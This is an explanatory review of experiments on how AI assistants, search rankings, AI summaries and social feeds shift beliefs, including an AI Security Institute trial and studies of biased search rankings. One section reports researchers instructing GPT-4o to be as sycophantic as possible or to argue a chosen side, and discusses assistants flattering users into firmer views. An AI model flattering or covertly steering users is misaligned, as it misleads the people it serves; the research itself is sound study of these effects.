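# Conversational AI, Search Engines and Social Media Feeds: The Evidence on Belief Change

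## How the three channels deliver information, and how belief change is measured

Conversational AI assistants, search engines and social media feeds are three of the main channels through which people encounter facts and arguments online. An assistant is a chat-based AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers in its own words and can take follow-up questions. A search engine responds to a query with a ranked list of links to pages that other people wrote. A feed is a stream of posts that a social media platform selects and orders for each user. Researchers have studied how all three affect people's beliefs, but they have used different methods and units, so the results are hard to compare without knowing how each channel works and what each type of measurement means.

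### How a search engine ranks pages

A search engine has to work out what a short query means and then rank a huge number of pages by how well they match it. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes the main steps. Language models first interpret the query, correcting spelling and matching synonyms, so that a search for "change laptop brightness" also finds a manufacturer's page on how to "adjust" it. The system then assesses relevance, partly from keywords in a page's headings and text and partly from pooled data on how earlier users interacted with the results. Next, it assesses quality, partly by whether other prominent websites link to the page. Ease of use, such as fast loading on a phone, works roughly as a tie-breaker. The weight of each factor depends on the query, so freshness counts for more in a search for news than in one for a dictionary definition.

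The user's location, settings and past searches also affect the order of results, though Google states that its systems do not try to infer anyone's politics and that political leaning has no influence on ranking. That statement is about the ranking's inputs, and a ranking that ignores viewpoint can still produce a one-sided first page if the well-linked sites on a topic mostly take one side.

### How a feed selects posts

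A social media feed selects posts without a query from the user. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, in a version from June 2026, describes how Facebook ranks posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages. The system gathers every eligible post, and a lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then predict how the user will react to each one, using signals such as how long the user lingered on similar posts and how often they scrolled quickly past posts from the same friend. The system turns these predictions into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. A separate process, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, adds public posts from strangers based on the user's interests and past engagement. The ranked feed is the default, but users can switch to a "Following" view in reverse chronological order.

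X, the platform formerly called Twitter, has published code that shows the scoring step more exactly. For each candidate post a model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is then

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

with positive weights for actions such as liking and negative ones for blocking, muting and reporting.

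Changing the weights can change which post ranks higher. In an invented example, a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A more quarrelsome post, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.34 and ranks higher. If the platform cuts the weight of a reply to 1, the order reverses. The formula does not take into account whether a post is true or which side it takes.

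The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described an earlier release of Twitter's code as the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. The later release may reveal less to outsiders, since *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a January 2026 comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, noted that the weights appeared to be missing. There, the institute's Gregor Wiedemann argued that a slant no longer has to appear in the code, because a model that learns from past reactions will favour whatever provokes them, which in Wiedemann's view is disproportionately populist and right-wing material. This is an expert's opinion about a mechanism, and measuring its effect on users requires an experiment.

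### How an assistant composes an answer

An assistant produces new text using a large language model, which calculates what is most likely to come next in the conversation and adds it, as CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's completions are close to random. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts the model's internal numbers until "right" or "around" becomes likely. Because several continuations are plausible, the system includes some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

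A model trained only to predict text would write fluently but have no consistent manner. Developers therefore train it further to shape its behaviour. This stage, called post-training, produces much of an assistant's tone and readiness to take sides. Many assistants can also search the web for current pages before they answer, but the user still reads the assistant's wording and sees only the sources it cites.

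OpenAI trains its models towards a published set of rules called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of the user. Developers and users can change defaults such as tone and even point of view. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction is supposed to override them. By default, the model should also avoid steering users with an agenda, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The company concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, so the rules are best read as intentions.

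### AI summaries inside search

Search engines and AI assistants now overlap. For many queries, Google places an AI summary, called an AI Overview, above the links. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains that a version of its Gemini model writes the summary using Search's ordinary ranking systems, and that the text is meant to be supported by top web results. AI Mode, the more conversational version, breaks a question into several related searches, runs them at once and combines the results. Google aims for neutral answers in AI Mode, but acknowledges that if most web content on a topic takes one view, the answer may too.

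According to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, users have been able to ask follow-up questions in an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode since May 2026, and AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by then. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) got an AI Overview for 57.8% of 11,000 queries, and the share varied widely by topic (84% for business, 34% for sports).

AI summaries in search results make the channels harder to compare. *The New Shape of Search* (2026), which compares browsing sessions built around assistants with sessions built around search, leaves Google's built-in AI out of the assistant group and acknowledges that some of its "search" sessions therefore contained AI answers. A comparison of "search" with "assistants" from 2022 contrasts links with prose, but one from 2026 may contrast two kinds of AI-written prose unless the researchers removed the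 summaries.

### Five differences that matter for belief

| | Search engine | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | The user, with a query | The platform, once the user opens the app | The user, with a question or task |
| Are rival sources visible? | Yes, as separate links on one page | Sometimes, scattered among other posts | Only where the answer mentions or cites them |
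| Can the user argue back? | No, only search again | With other people, in replies | Yes, and the next answer takes up the objection |
| How far is the content fitted to the user? | Lightly, by location, settings and history | Heavily, by predicted reactions | To the question and conversation, and to stored memories where these are on |
| Who controls the slant? | The operator ranks; outside authors write | The operator sets the weights; users supply posts and reactions | The operator, then developers and users within its limits |

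The table describes each channel in its basic form, and several cells need qualifying. An assistant usually waits for a question, but Google has announced "information agents" for its search engine that monitor the web continuously and send the user updates, which is closer to how a feed works.

Visible sources are also a limited safeguard. The first page of a Google search holds nine or ten ordinary results, while the OpenAI model that Huang and colleagues tested with web search cited a median of three. Citations help only readers who open them, and Huang and colleagues quote a Pew Research Center finding that users clicked a source inside an AI summary in just 1% of visits. Readers therefore mostly depend on the summary's wording, which tends to be firm. Google's summaries contained 60% less tentative language ("maybe", "perhaps") than answers from the OpenAI model without web access.

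The clearest difference between assistants and the other two channels is that users can argue with an assistant. A user who doubts an assistant's claim can say so and get a reply to that exact point, while someone who doubts a web page has to find another page that addresses the doubt. This could make false beliefs easier to correct or to implant, and it could also let users persuade an assistant to agree with what they already think.

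A feed fits content to the user by choosing among existing posts, whereas an assistant can word the same content differently for each person. How much assistants do this in practice has to be measured. For the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked identical election questions in their own accounts with ChatGPT's memory on and off. According to a passage quoted in Tameez (2026), the answers with memory on were only 3% shorter and had slightly fewer citations of government websites.

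The operator of each channel largely controls its slant and can use that control quickly. In February 2026, between two rounds of a study of Google's written AI answers to election queries, Google stopped giving those answers in its browser's private mode and showed only links, CyberScoop reported. Outside authors write the pages that a search engine ranks, and other users write the posts in a feed, but the operator of an assistant has more direct influence because its training shapes the sentences themselves. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages (standing instructions that accompany a conversation) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also sells advertising in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence the answers and, during the test, cannot appear near political topics. Outsiders can audit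 the answers for signs of bias, but they cannot easily check how a company arrived at them.

### Experiments and their units

A belief is what someone takes to be true, such as that crime rose last year. An attitude is how far someone favours a policy, person or group, such as support for longer prison sentences. Someone may accept a corrected crime figure and still want longer sentences as much as before, so a study that finds a change in either beliefs or attitudes has not shown a change in both.

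Most of the evidence on assistants comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to read or discuss set material inside a questionnaire and then ask for their views. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes the usual design, in which participants talk with a chatbot and researchers compare their later attitudes with those of a control group that had no such conversation. Often another group reads a static message, so that researchers can test whether dialogue has any additional effect. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, a difference between large groups is good evidence that the treatment caused it. But participants are paid to attend to material that they might ignore at home.

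In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a system they use in everyday life, such as a feed in its usual order or in chronological order. People give it as much attention as they normally would, and some ignore it. The measured effect is closer to the one most readers care about, but it is usually smaller and takes many more participants to detect.

The results come in several units:

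- **Points on a scale.** Many studies ask for agreement from 0 to 100 and report the average move. A move of 10 points can mean that everyone shifted by 10, or that one person in ten shifted by 100 and the rest stayed put.
- **Percentage points.** These count the change in a share. If support for a candidate rises from 40% to 44% of voters, it has risen by 4 percentage points, which is a 10% increase on where it began.
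- **Standard deviation (SD) effect.** This is the change in average views divided by the usual spread of views, and it lets readers compare studies that used different scales. If answers typically spread by 25 points around the average, a move of 5 points is an effect of 0.2 SD. The same 5 points would be 0.5 SD on a question where people differ by only 10.

Field experiments need two further terms because people assigned a treatment do not always receive it. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned the treatment, including on people it never reached. The effect among those reached is the intention-to-treat effect divided by the increase in the share of people treated that the assignment caused. For example, if researchers offer an assistant to half of their volunteers, 30% of that half might use it, while 10% of the other half find it on their own. The offer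 then raised use by 20 percentage points. If the half with the offer ends up 0.4 points higher on average, the effect among those reached is 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 points. This calculation is valid only if the offer changes views solely through use of the assistant and discourages nobody who would otherwise have used it. Even then, the 2-point effect applies to people who used the assistant because of the offer, and keen users who needed no offer may respond differently.

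Persistence is how much of an effect remains when researchers survey people again later. If the treated group stands 10 points above the control group right after a conversation and 4 points above it a month later, 40% of the effect has persisted. The later comparison also needs the control group, since events during that month can change everyone's beliefs. People who drop out before the second survey can also distort the estimate, particularly if the treatment made them more likely to leave.

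### Reach times effect

A channel's influence on a whole population depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how strongly it moves them:

**average effect in a population = share reached × average effect on those reached**

The identity follows from the definition of an average, because people whom a message does not reach contribute zero, provided that nobody passes it on to them. Suppose that a conversation with an assistant moves people by 10 points but only 5% of the population has one, while a feed moves people by 1 point but reaches 60%. The average effect is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points for the conversation and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points for the feed. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large effect in a survey experiment does not by itself establish a large influence on society.

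Assistants' influence on beliefs seems to be limited mainly by reach. Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than being persuasive, and opportunities for persuasion are rare in everyday use of assistants. An estimate that multiplies the number of people reached by the effect per person should count only people who received the treatment whose effect was measured. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but someone who asks it for a recipe has not received the treatment tested in a survey experiment. People who would choose to have a political conversation with an assistant may also respond differently from those whom researchers paid to have one, because they may hold firmer views or be unusually open to argument.

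### Three separate questions

Public debate about these channels often fails to distinguish between what a channel does by default, what it can do when someone steers it, and what it does over years. Evidence about one of these effects is only weak evidence about the others.

The default is what ordinary users see when nobody has set out to persuade them, such as the usual ranking, the usual feed, or an assistant with no special instructions. In the election audit that Tameez quotes, ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. An assistant that behaves this way is not campaigning, but it may still shift beliefs through the facts it selects.

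A researcher can instruct an assistant to argue for a policy, move favourable pages to the top of a set of search results, or fill a feed with one side's posts. Experiments of this kind measure how much a channel can change beliefs when someone steers it, which matters because a government, company or campaign might do so. They do not show that anyone is doing so, or how many people would keep using a channel steered this way. It is therefore a mistake to cite such a result as the effect of "using ChatGPT", or to treat the mild behaviour of the default product as proof that the technology cannot persuade.

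Effects over years are the hardest to study, and they depend heavily on how much of each change persists. If a channel pushes its users' views by 0.1 points every week in the same direction, and half of the accumulated change survives from one week to the next, the total levels off at 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 points. If 95% survives, it levels off at 2 points, ten times as much. An experiment that lasts a few weeks can easily miss the difference. Such an experiment also cannot capture any effect the channel has had on the supply of news and argument, because when researchers change the feeds of a few thousand volunteers, politicians and publishers keep writing for the feed that everyone else sees.

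## Experiments that compare assistants directly with search engines

To compare an assistant with a search engine fairly, researchers give people the same issue to look into, choose at random which tool each person uses, and measure beliefs afterwards. The few teams that have done this have mostly found that the two tools change beliefs by similar amounts, though some of the trials were too small to detect a meaningful difference.

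### The UK AI Security Institute's trial

The most detailed comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,147 UK residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned 584 people to research political issues with an assistant (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and 563 to use an internet search engine. Each person researched two of four issues: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. The other two served as a check, because people's answers can change simply from being asked the same questions twice.

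Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements from 1 to 7, before and after their research. On immigration, for example, one true statement was that more than 750,000 migrants arrived in the UK in 2023, and one false statement was that most migrants to the UK struggle to speak English. Someone who learned from the research should agree more with the true statements afterwards and less with the false ones.

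To get the main result, the team therefore took the growth in the gap in agreement between true and false statements on the issues people researched, and subtracted the growth on the issues they left alone. The difference was 0.26 in log-odds, the units of a model that predicts which of the seven answers on the rating scale a person will pick. Research thus raised the odds of a higher rating for a true statement, relative to a false one, by about 30% (e^0.26 ≈ 1.3). In scale points the shifts were small. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points with an assistant and 0.08 with search, while agreement with false ones fell by 0.18 and 0.10, respectively.

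The team used the same method for political views and for trust in politicians, media, experts and technology. The last column below gives the effect with an assistant minus the effect with search, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| What participants rated | Effect of researching | Difference between the tools |
|---|---|---|
| True statements over false ones | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
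| Progressive views over conservative ones | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |
| Distrust over trust | −0.08 (−0.17 to 0.01) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |

As the second row shows, participants had set out to research factual questions, but their political views also shifted in a progressive direction, by similar amounts with both tools. The study's design cannot determine whether this happened because the available sources lean progressive or because the facts on these four issues happen to favour progressive positions. The clearest advantage of assistants was speed. People finished both research tasks in an average of 17.9 minutes with an assistant, compared with 19.8 minutes with search.

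### Why a difference near zero does not prove equivalence

Before the analysis, Luettgau and colleagues decided that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be too small to matter. To show that the tools are equivalent, the whole interval for the difference would have to fit inside that zone, but it runs from −0.09 to 0.13. They cite the interval enclosing the zone as support for their conclusion, which reverses the test. A tiny experiment would also produce an interval wide enough to enclose the zone, and that would not show the tools are equivalent.

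The interval leaves room for either tool to be substantially more effective. If the average effect of research is 0.26 and the true difference between the tools is 0.13, the upper end of the interval, the effect is 0.26 + 0.065 = 0.325 with an assistant and 0.26 − 0.065 = 0.195 with search, so assistants are about two-thirds more effective. At the lower end, the effect is 0.215 with an assistant and 0.305 with search, so search is about 40% more effective. Intervals narrow with the square root of the sample size, so fitting this one within the ±0.05 zone would take roughly (0.11 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 4.8 times as many people, or about 5,500, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

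Even at the lower end of the trial's interval, people who used an assistant became better informed. This is evidence against the fear that assistants' mistakes would leave their users believing more falsehoods, at least on well-covered issues like these.

The trial may have missed a difference between the tools for two reasons. First, its answer key is debatable in places. It counts as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, although some researchers have claimed this. Such errors shrink the measured effect of both tools and make them harder to tell apart. Second, the authors describe their search condition as free of AI and did not test the newest assistants, so their result is best read as a baseline for an earlier generation of both tools.

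### Prompts to persuade or flatter

In follow-up experiments with 1,711 people, the same team tested whether hidden instructions would change the outcome. Some participants used GPT-4o with its ordinary settings. For others, the team gave GPT-4o a list of the user's views on the issue and told it to be as sycophantic as possible. For a third group, the team told it to argue for a randomly chosen side using only accurate information. The instructions made no detectable difference to how well people separated true statements from false ones (estimate 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

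Assistants may still be able to persuade or flatter people into changing their views. The task was to find out facts, and the persuasive version was not allowed to state false ones, so there was little reason to expect people to become less informed. An assistant that argues for tougher sentencing with accurate crime figures can change someone's political views while leaving them better informed.

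The effects on political views may also have cancelled out. If the assistant pushed half of its users 0.5 points towards tougher sentences and the other half 0.5 points away from them, the average would stay the same even though everyone had moved. The statistical model that Luettgau and colleagues describe has no term for the side the assistant argued, so it would not detect this. The effects of flattery could cancel out in the same way, because it would make progressives more progressive and conservatives more conservative. The team's measure of extremism would not detect that either, since it counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, not those who moved further out on their own side. The follow-up does show that these prompts did no large harm to factual learning.

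### Two more trials with a search engine

*AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports two nationally representative survey experiments in the United States, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. Participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, Google Search or no help at all. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and were confident in what they had learned. They did not differ substantively from Google users on either measure. This matches the pattern in the British trial, on partly different topics. Adding a group with no help makes it clearer that looking things up produced the learning.

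Taylor and Richey also report that engaging directly with ChatGPT improved people's comprehension of what they had researched, compared with using Google. If "engaging" means choosing to use the tool actively, this is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because keen users may have understood more anyway.

Both of these trials concern facts, whereas *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) studied debates without a right answer, such as whether students should wear school uniforms or whether bottled water should be banned. The 194 participants listed arguments for and against, gave their own position, researched the topic with either a custom search engine or a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and then repeated the writing task. Chatbot users added an average of 2.77 new arguments and search users 2.58. Reasoning scores, on a scale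 from 0 to 4, averaged 2.82 for chatbot users and 2.85 for search users. These results did not support the researchers' prediction that chatbot users would come up with fewer new arguments and reason less critically.

Most people in both groups kept the position they started with.

| Change in position | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Strengthened | 16.3% | 17.7% |
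| Weakened | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Changed sides | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Each group had fewer than a hundred people, so the difference in the last row is about five people against three. Yu and colleagues planned their sample size to detect a moderate difference in learning (about half a standard deviation), so they could easily have missed a smaller one. About two-thirds of their participants lived in South Africa, and most had a degree. The topics were old debates, and many people had probably already made up their minds about them. Participants who began with strong opinions showed less critical reasoning whichever tool they used.

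Participants also spent longer with the chatbot this time, an average of 479 seconds compared with 329 for search. The time savings in the British trial therefore do not hold for assistants in general. They may depend on the task, since someone checking a figure can stop once they find it, while someone exploring a debate can keep asking questions.

### The same information as a conversation or as text

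Assistants and search engines differ in both what information they give people and how they give it. Some experiments keep the information the same, or nearly the same, to isolate the effect of conversation.

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, compared a chatbot with a web page in an experiment with 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. California lets voters decide some laws directly, and the state publishes an official guide to each proposal. Half of the participants received the guide as a web page, and the other half received BallotBot, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini that drew its answers from the guide. Everyone then answered five questions about a proposal on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties, with the guide or the chatbot open beside the quiz.

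For basic questions, whose answers were on the first page or two of the guide, BallotBot made no difference to accuracy. For questions that required reading further, people with the guide got 75.7% right, and people with BallotBot scored 13.7 percentage points higher. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer to these harder questions, though much of that may be because they gave fewer wrong answers.

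A week later, participants took a similar quiz without either tool, and the two groups scored about the same. The estimated difference was −0.3 percentage points (standard error 1.7), so a lasting advantage of more than about 3 points is unlikely. The earlier gain may never have been a gain in knowledge, although Ash and colleagues describe it as one that did not persist. The first quiz was open-book and paid people for correct answers, so it measured how well they could find answers with each tool, while the second measured what they remembered. In about 35% of all exchanges with BallotBot, users had pasted the survey question into the chat box.

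BallotBot had no clear effect on how people voted, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. Support for the proposal on criminal penalties was 9 points higher among BallotBot users, with a standard error of 6.3 points, so the plausible range is about −3 to +21. Only 913 of the original participants answered the survey after the election, and the estimate for each proposal uses only a fraction of them.

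An experiment on news in the United States and India was less favourable to conversational AI. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025) randomly assigned 922 people to four formats. These varied in whether GPT-4o or Google News retrieved the articles and whether a chatbot guided people through them. People who received GPT-4o's selection reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, particularly with the chatbot.

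There are reasons to be careful with this result. Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Supplementary materials* show that the chatbot was a Llama model from Meta, instructed to act as a tutor and not to answer the questions directly, which is unlike what most people get from ChatGPT. The "GPT-4o" articles came from a news database that stood in for ChatGPT's own web search. About 95% of the Indian participants had a master's degree or a doctorate.

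Jaidka returned to the question with another team and a larger sample in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026). The study, run in the United States, India and Singapore, used genuine photographs with false captions and had about 2,200 people in its main analysis. One group saw unrelated news. The others received a correction as bare links to sources, as a written explanation, or through a chatbot that asked questions about the picture, the source and the evidence before it gave a verdict.

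Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was better than the unaided group at telling true captions from false ones, by about 0.10 SD. The improvement was 0.04 SD with the written explanation and 0.02 SD with the links, but neither effect differed reliably from zero. The gap between the chatbot and the written explanation is small enough to be chance, so these results don't establish that the chatbot worked better. All three formats made people less willing to share false items by similar amounts, 0.11 to 0.12 SD.

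A week later, no format had any advantage left. Jaidka and colleagues also argue that the chatbot group declined more than the others, which would suggest that people had relied on the chatbot and learned nothing they could use without it. The pooled estimate is consistent with a larger decline but could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Clearer declines appear only in certain countries with certain ways of measuring the change, and one of the American estimates shows the opposite. The evidence that the small early gain disappeared is much stronger than the evidence that conversation left people worse off.

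### How the user's wording limits both tools

Search engines and assistants may produce similar results partly because both depend on what the user types. Someone who suspects that coffee is harmful tends to look up its risks, and a system designed to return relevant results will then supply them. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, traced this process through 21 studies with a total of 9,906 participants.

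They first asked 768 people for their views on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then for the search term they would use to learn more. On every topic, people's views predicted the slant of their search terms, though only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24), and many search terms had no slant. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of these people said they had wanted to confirm what they already believed, so the slant seems to be mostly unintentional.

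To test whether wording matters, the researchers randomly assigned people to google opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups ended up with different beliefs on all six topics. To check that the phrase alone was not responsible, the researchers showed other people identical, balanced results under different search terms, and found no difference in beliefs. A further study replaced Google's results with answers from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. The answers mentioned the opposing view, but beliefs still followed the query. Opposite queries about gas prices separated the groups by 0.54 standard deviations with Google and 0.53 with ChatGPT, compared with 0.29 and 0.53 for crime rates and 1.39 and 0.50 for nuclear energy.

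The effect occurred with both Google and ChatGPT, but these figures don't show which tool has the larger effect, because Leung and Urminsky did not randomly assign people between them. The figures also exaggerate what happens when people choose their own words, because the assigned phrases were fully one-sided. In a study in which people wrote their own caffeine searches, the slant of the search term accounted for only about 7% of the link between beliefs before and after the search. Most of the persistence of people's views must have had other causes, including that one page of search results gives people little reason to change their minds.

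In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether people word their queries more one-sidedly when they use a chatbot. They randomly assigned 115 Americans to research universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) or student debt relief. One group used a conventional search engine, another used a GPT-4 chatbot that linked to its sources, and a third used the chatbot without links. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic.

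The share of queries that favoured the user's existing view exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points with search and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbots. The difference is clear, but people made only about three and a half queries each, so it amounts to roughly half a query per person. Links to sources did not reduce this difference. The gap may arise because people write fuller and more opinionated sentences to a chatbot than to a search box.

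However, the more slanted questions did not lead to a detectable difference in attitudes, and the essays people wrote afterwards were equally one-sided in all three groups. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral systems still supplied fairly balanced information. They did find one sign of polarization. When participants later read one article that supported their view and one that did not, chatbot users favoured the supportive one by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, and search users by 0.8. This result is tentative and worth replicating, because each group had only about 40 people and none took a similar reading test beforehand. In a second experiment, with 213 people, queries became even more one-sided when the chatbot expressed the user's own opinion.

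If narrow questions cause the problem, broader answers might fix it. Leung and Urminsky first tried relying on users to correct the problem themselves, with little success. A second search did not reduce the influence of people's earlier views. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the effect of the search term.

Changing the answers worked better. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. The researchers had told the chatbot to give half of them the most relevant answer and to cover several perspectives for the rest. People who received the broader answers had a more favourable view of ageing minds afterwards (3.98 against 3.40), and rated the answers just as useful and relevant. An operator could apparently broaden an assistant's answers with one line of instructions without annoying its users.

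The chatbot study shows only that different answers left people with different average beliefs, which Leung and Urminsky describe as more "belief updating". It does not show that the broad answers made people more accurate. The study of self-written caffeine searches gives better evidence of updating. Earlier views predicted later ones somewhat less strongly among participants who had to use the balanced phrase "caffeine health benefits and risks" (a coefficient of 0.55) than among those who used their own words (0.64). Leung and Urminsky expect less benefit on political topics where people resist changing their minds. Where much of the material online is false, broader results could also show some users misinformation that a narrow search would have left out.

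### Assistants compared with feeds

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to get information from either an assistant or a social media feed. The studies above all start with a question, but on any given day a feed may contain nothing about the issue the researchers are studying.

A fair trial comparing assistants with feeds would probably have to run for weeks. Researchers could ask volunteers to follow the news through one or the other, then test their beliefs about events that both had covered. Showing people the same claims as posts or as an assistant's answers would be quicker, but it would leave out the way feeds select posts by predicting users' reactions. For now, any comparison has to rely on separate experiments on assistants and on feeds, which also differ in topic and length.

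## Experiments on search rankings and AI summaries

The trials above compared whole tools. Other experiments keep the search engine and change parts of its results page, such as the order of the links or the emphasis of an AI summary. Users' own wording can also slant a page, as the narrow search effect shows, but in most of these experiments the researchers slant it, and participants have no particular reason to suspect this.

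A search ranking can change people's opinions even if every page on it is accurate. Most people read only a few results near the top, so the order determines which arguments they see. They also tend to assume that the search engine has put the best pages first. In a 2012 Pew survey quoted in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), 66% of search users called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information. Someone who reads four favourable articles about a candidate in a row, on a results page they believe to be neutral, will probably attribute the good coverage to the candidate's merits and not consider the ranking.

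### The search engine manipulation effect

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson named this effect in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in *America's Digital Shield*, written testimony to the US Senate. They built a mock search engine, Kadoodle, that looked and worked much like Google. Participants read short biographies of the candidates in an election and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle before answering again.

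All participants could open the same 30 real web pages, spread over five pages of results. One group saw the pages most favourable to one candidate first and those most favourable to the rival last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither.

In the first four experiments, Americans answered questions about Australia's 2010 election, because few of them would have a view on Julia Gillard or Tony Abbott. Three of these experiments had 102 participants each, and the fourth had 2,100. The fifth had 2,150 participants, all undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election. They were split into three groups, each shown a ranking that favoured a different candidate, with no neutral group.

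Epstein and Robertson's main measure, "vote manipulation power", is the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the favoured candidate after seeing a slanted ranking. This differs from the share of voters who changed their minds. The last column below gives the same results as a share of everyone who saw a slanted ranking, calculated from the paper's vote counts.

| Experiment | Chose the favoured candidate, before and after | Manipulation power | Net gain among all who saw a slanted ranking |
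|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment, San Diego | 31, then 46 of 68 | 48.4% | 22.1 points |
| US online experiment | 701, then 961 of 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 points |
| India, during the election | 728, then 805 of 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 points |

The shifts in the American experiments are large for a few minutes of reading. The Indian result is much smaller, and it is the only one from voters in a live campaign. Epstein and Robertson raise it to 19.8% by excluding 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate, arguing that a search company could avoid showing slanted results to such people. But some of those 56 would have changed their minds anyway, and the calculation still includes everyone who moved toward the favoured candidate for reasons unrelated to the rankings.

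Few participants seemed to notice the slant. In the first experiment, 75% showed no awareness of it. In a later experiment, the researchers disguised it by moving one page that favoured the rival into third place, and nobody appeared to notice. In India, 99.5% showed no awareness. The researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings "bothered" participants, to avoid suggesting the slant to them. They acknowledge that this probably missed some people who had noticed.

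### Attempts to reproduce and suppress the effect

In 2015, Epstein, Robertson and two other researchers repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, most of them American, using the British contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Manipulation power was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. A warning banner stating that the page favoured one candidate cut the figure to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result cut it further, to 13.8%. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower-ranked pages, which fits the idea that the effect depends on people stopping near the top of the list.

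Epstein and colleagues conclude that only alternating the results between candidates eliminates the effect completely. This is nearly true by definition, because an alternating page is the control condition and has almost no slant. The finding that a clear warning removed roughly two-thirds of the shift is more useful.

Noticing the bias without a warning did not protect people. Among participants who saw no warning, manipulation power was 67.9% for those who showed awareness of the bias and 36.8% for the rest. However, only about 8% showed awareness, and they may have differed from the others in ways that made them easier to influence.

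Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, found the effect on topics other than elections. In experiments with 1,137 Americans, manipulation power was 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. The 25.0% figure reflects a rise from 124 to 155 of 246 people choosing the favoured view, or 12.6 percentage points. The researchers excluded anyone with strong beliefs about the topic and collected the data in 2016, long before AI summaries. These replications make it unlikely that the original result was due to chance, but Epstein is an author of all three papers, and all use the same kind of closed mock search engine.

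### Rival sources and existing views

Unlike Kadoodle's users, real voters already have opinions about the candidates and hear about them from other sources. Epstein and Robertson raised both points, so they ran an experiment in India, where participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10.

The drop from 37.1% to 10.6% supports the objection, though the two samples also differed in country and number of candidates. The American online experiment allows a closer comparison within one sample, where manipulation power was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who reported knowing them well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, found a similar pattern across topics. They gave 483 people a results page with an AI overview and an AI-generated podcast on the same question. Attitudes changed less on abortion,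 gun control and immigration than on milder disputes such as whether obesity is a disease.

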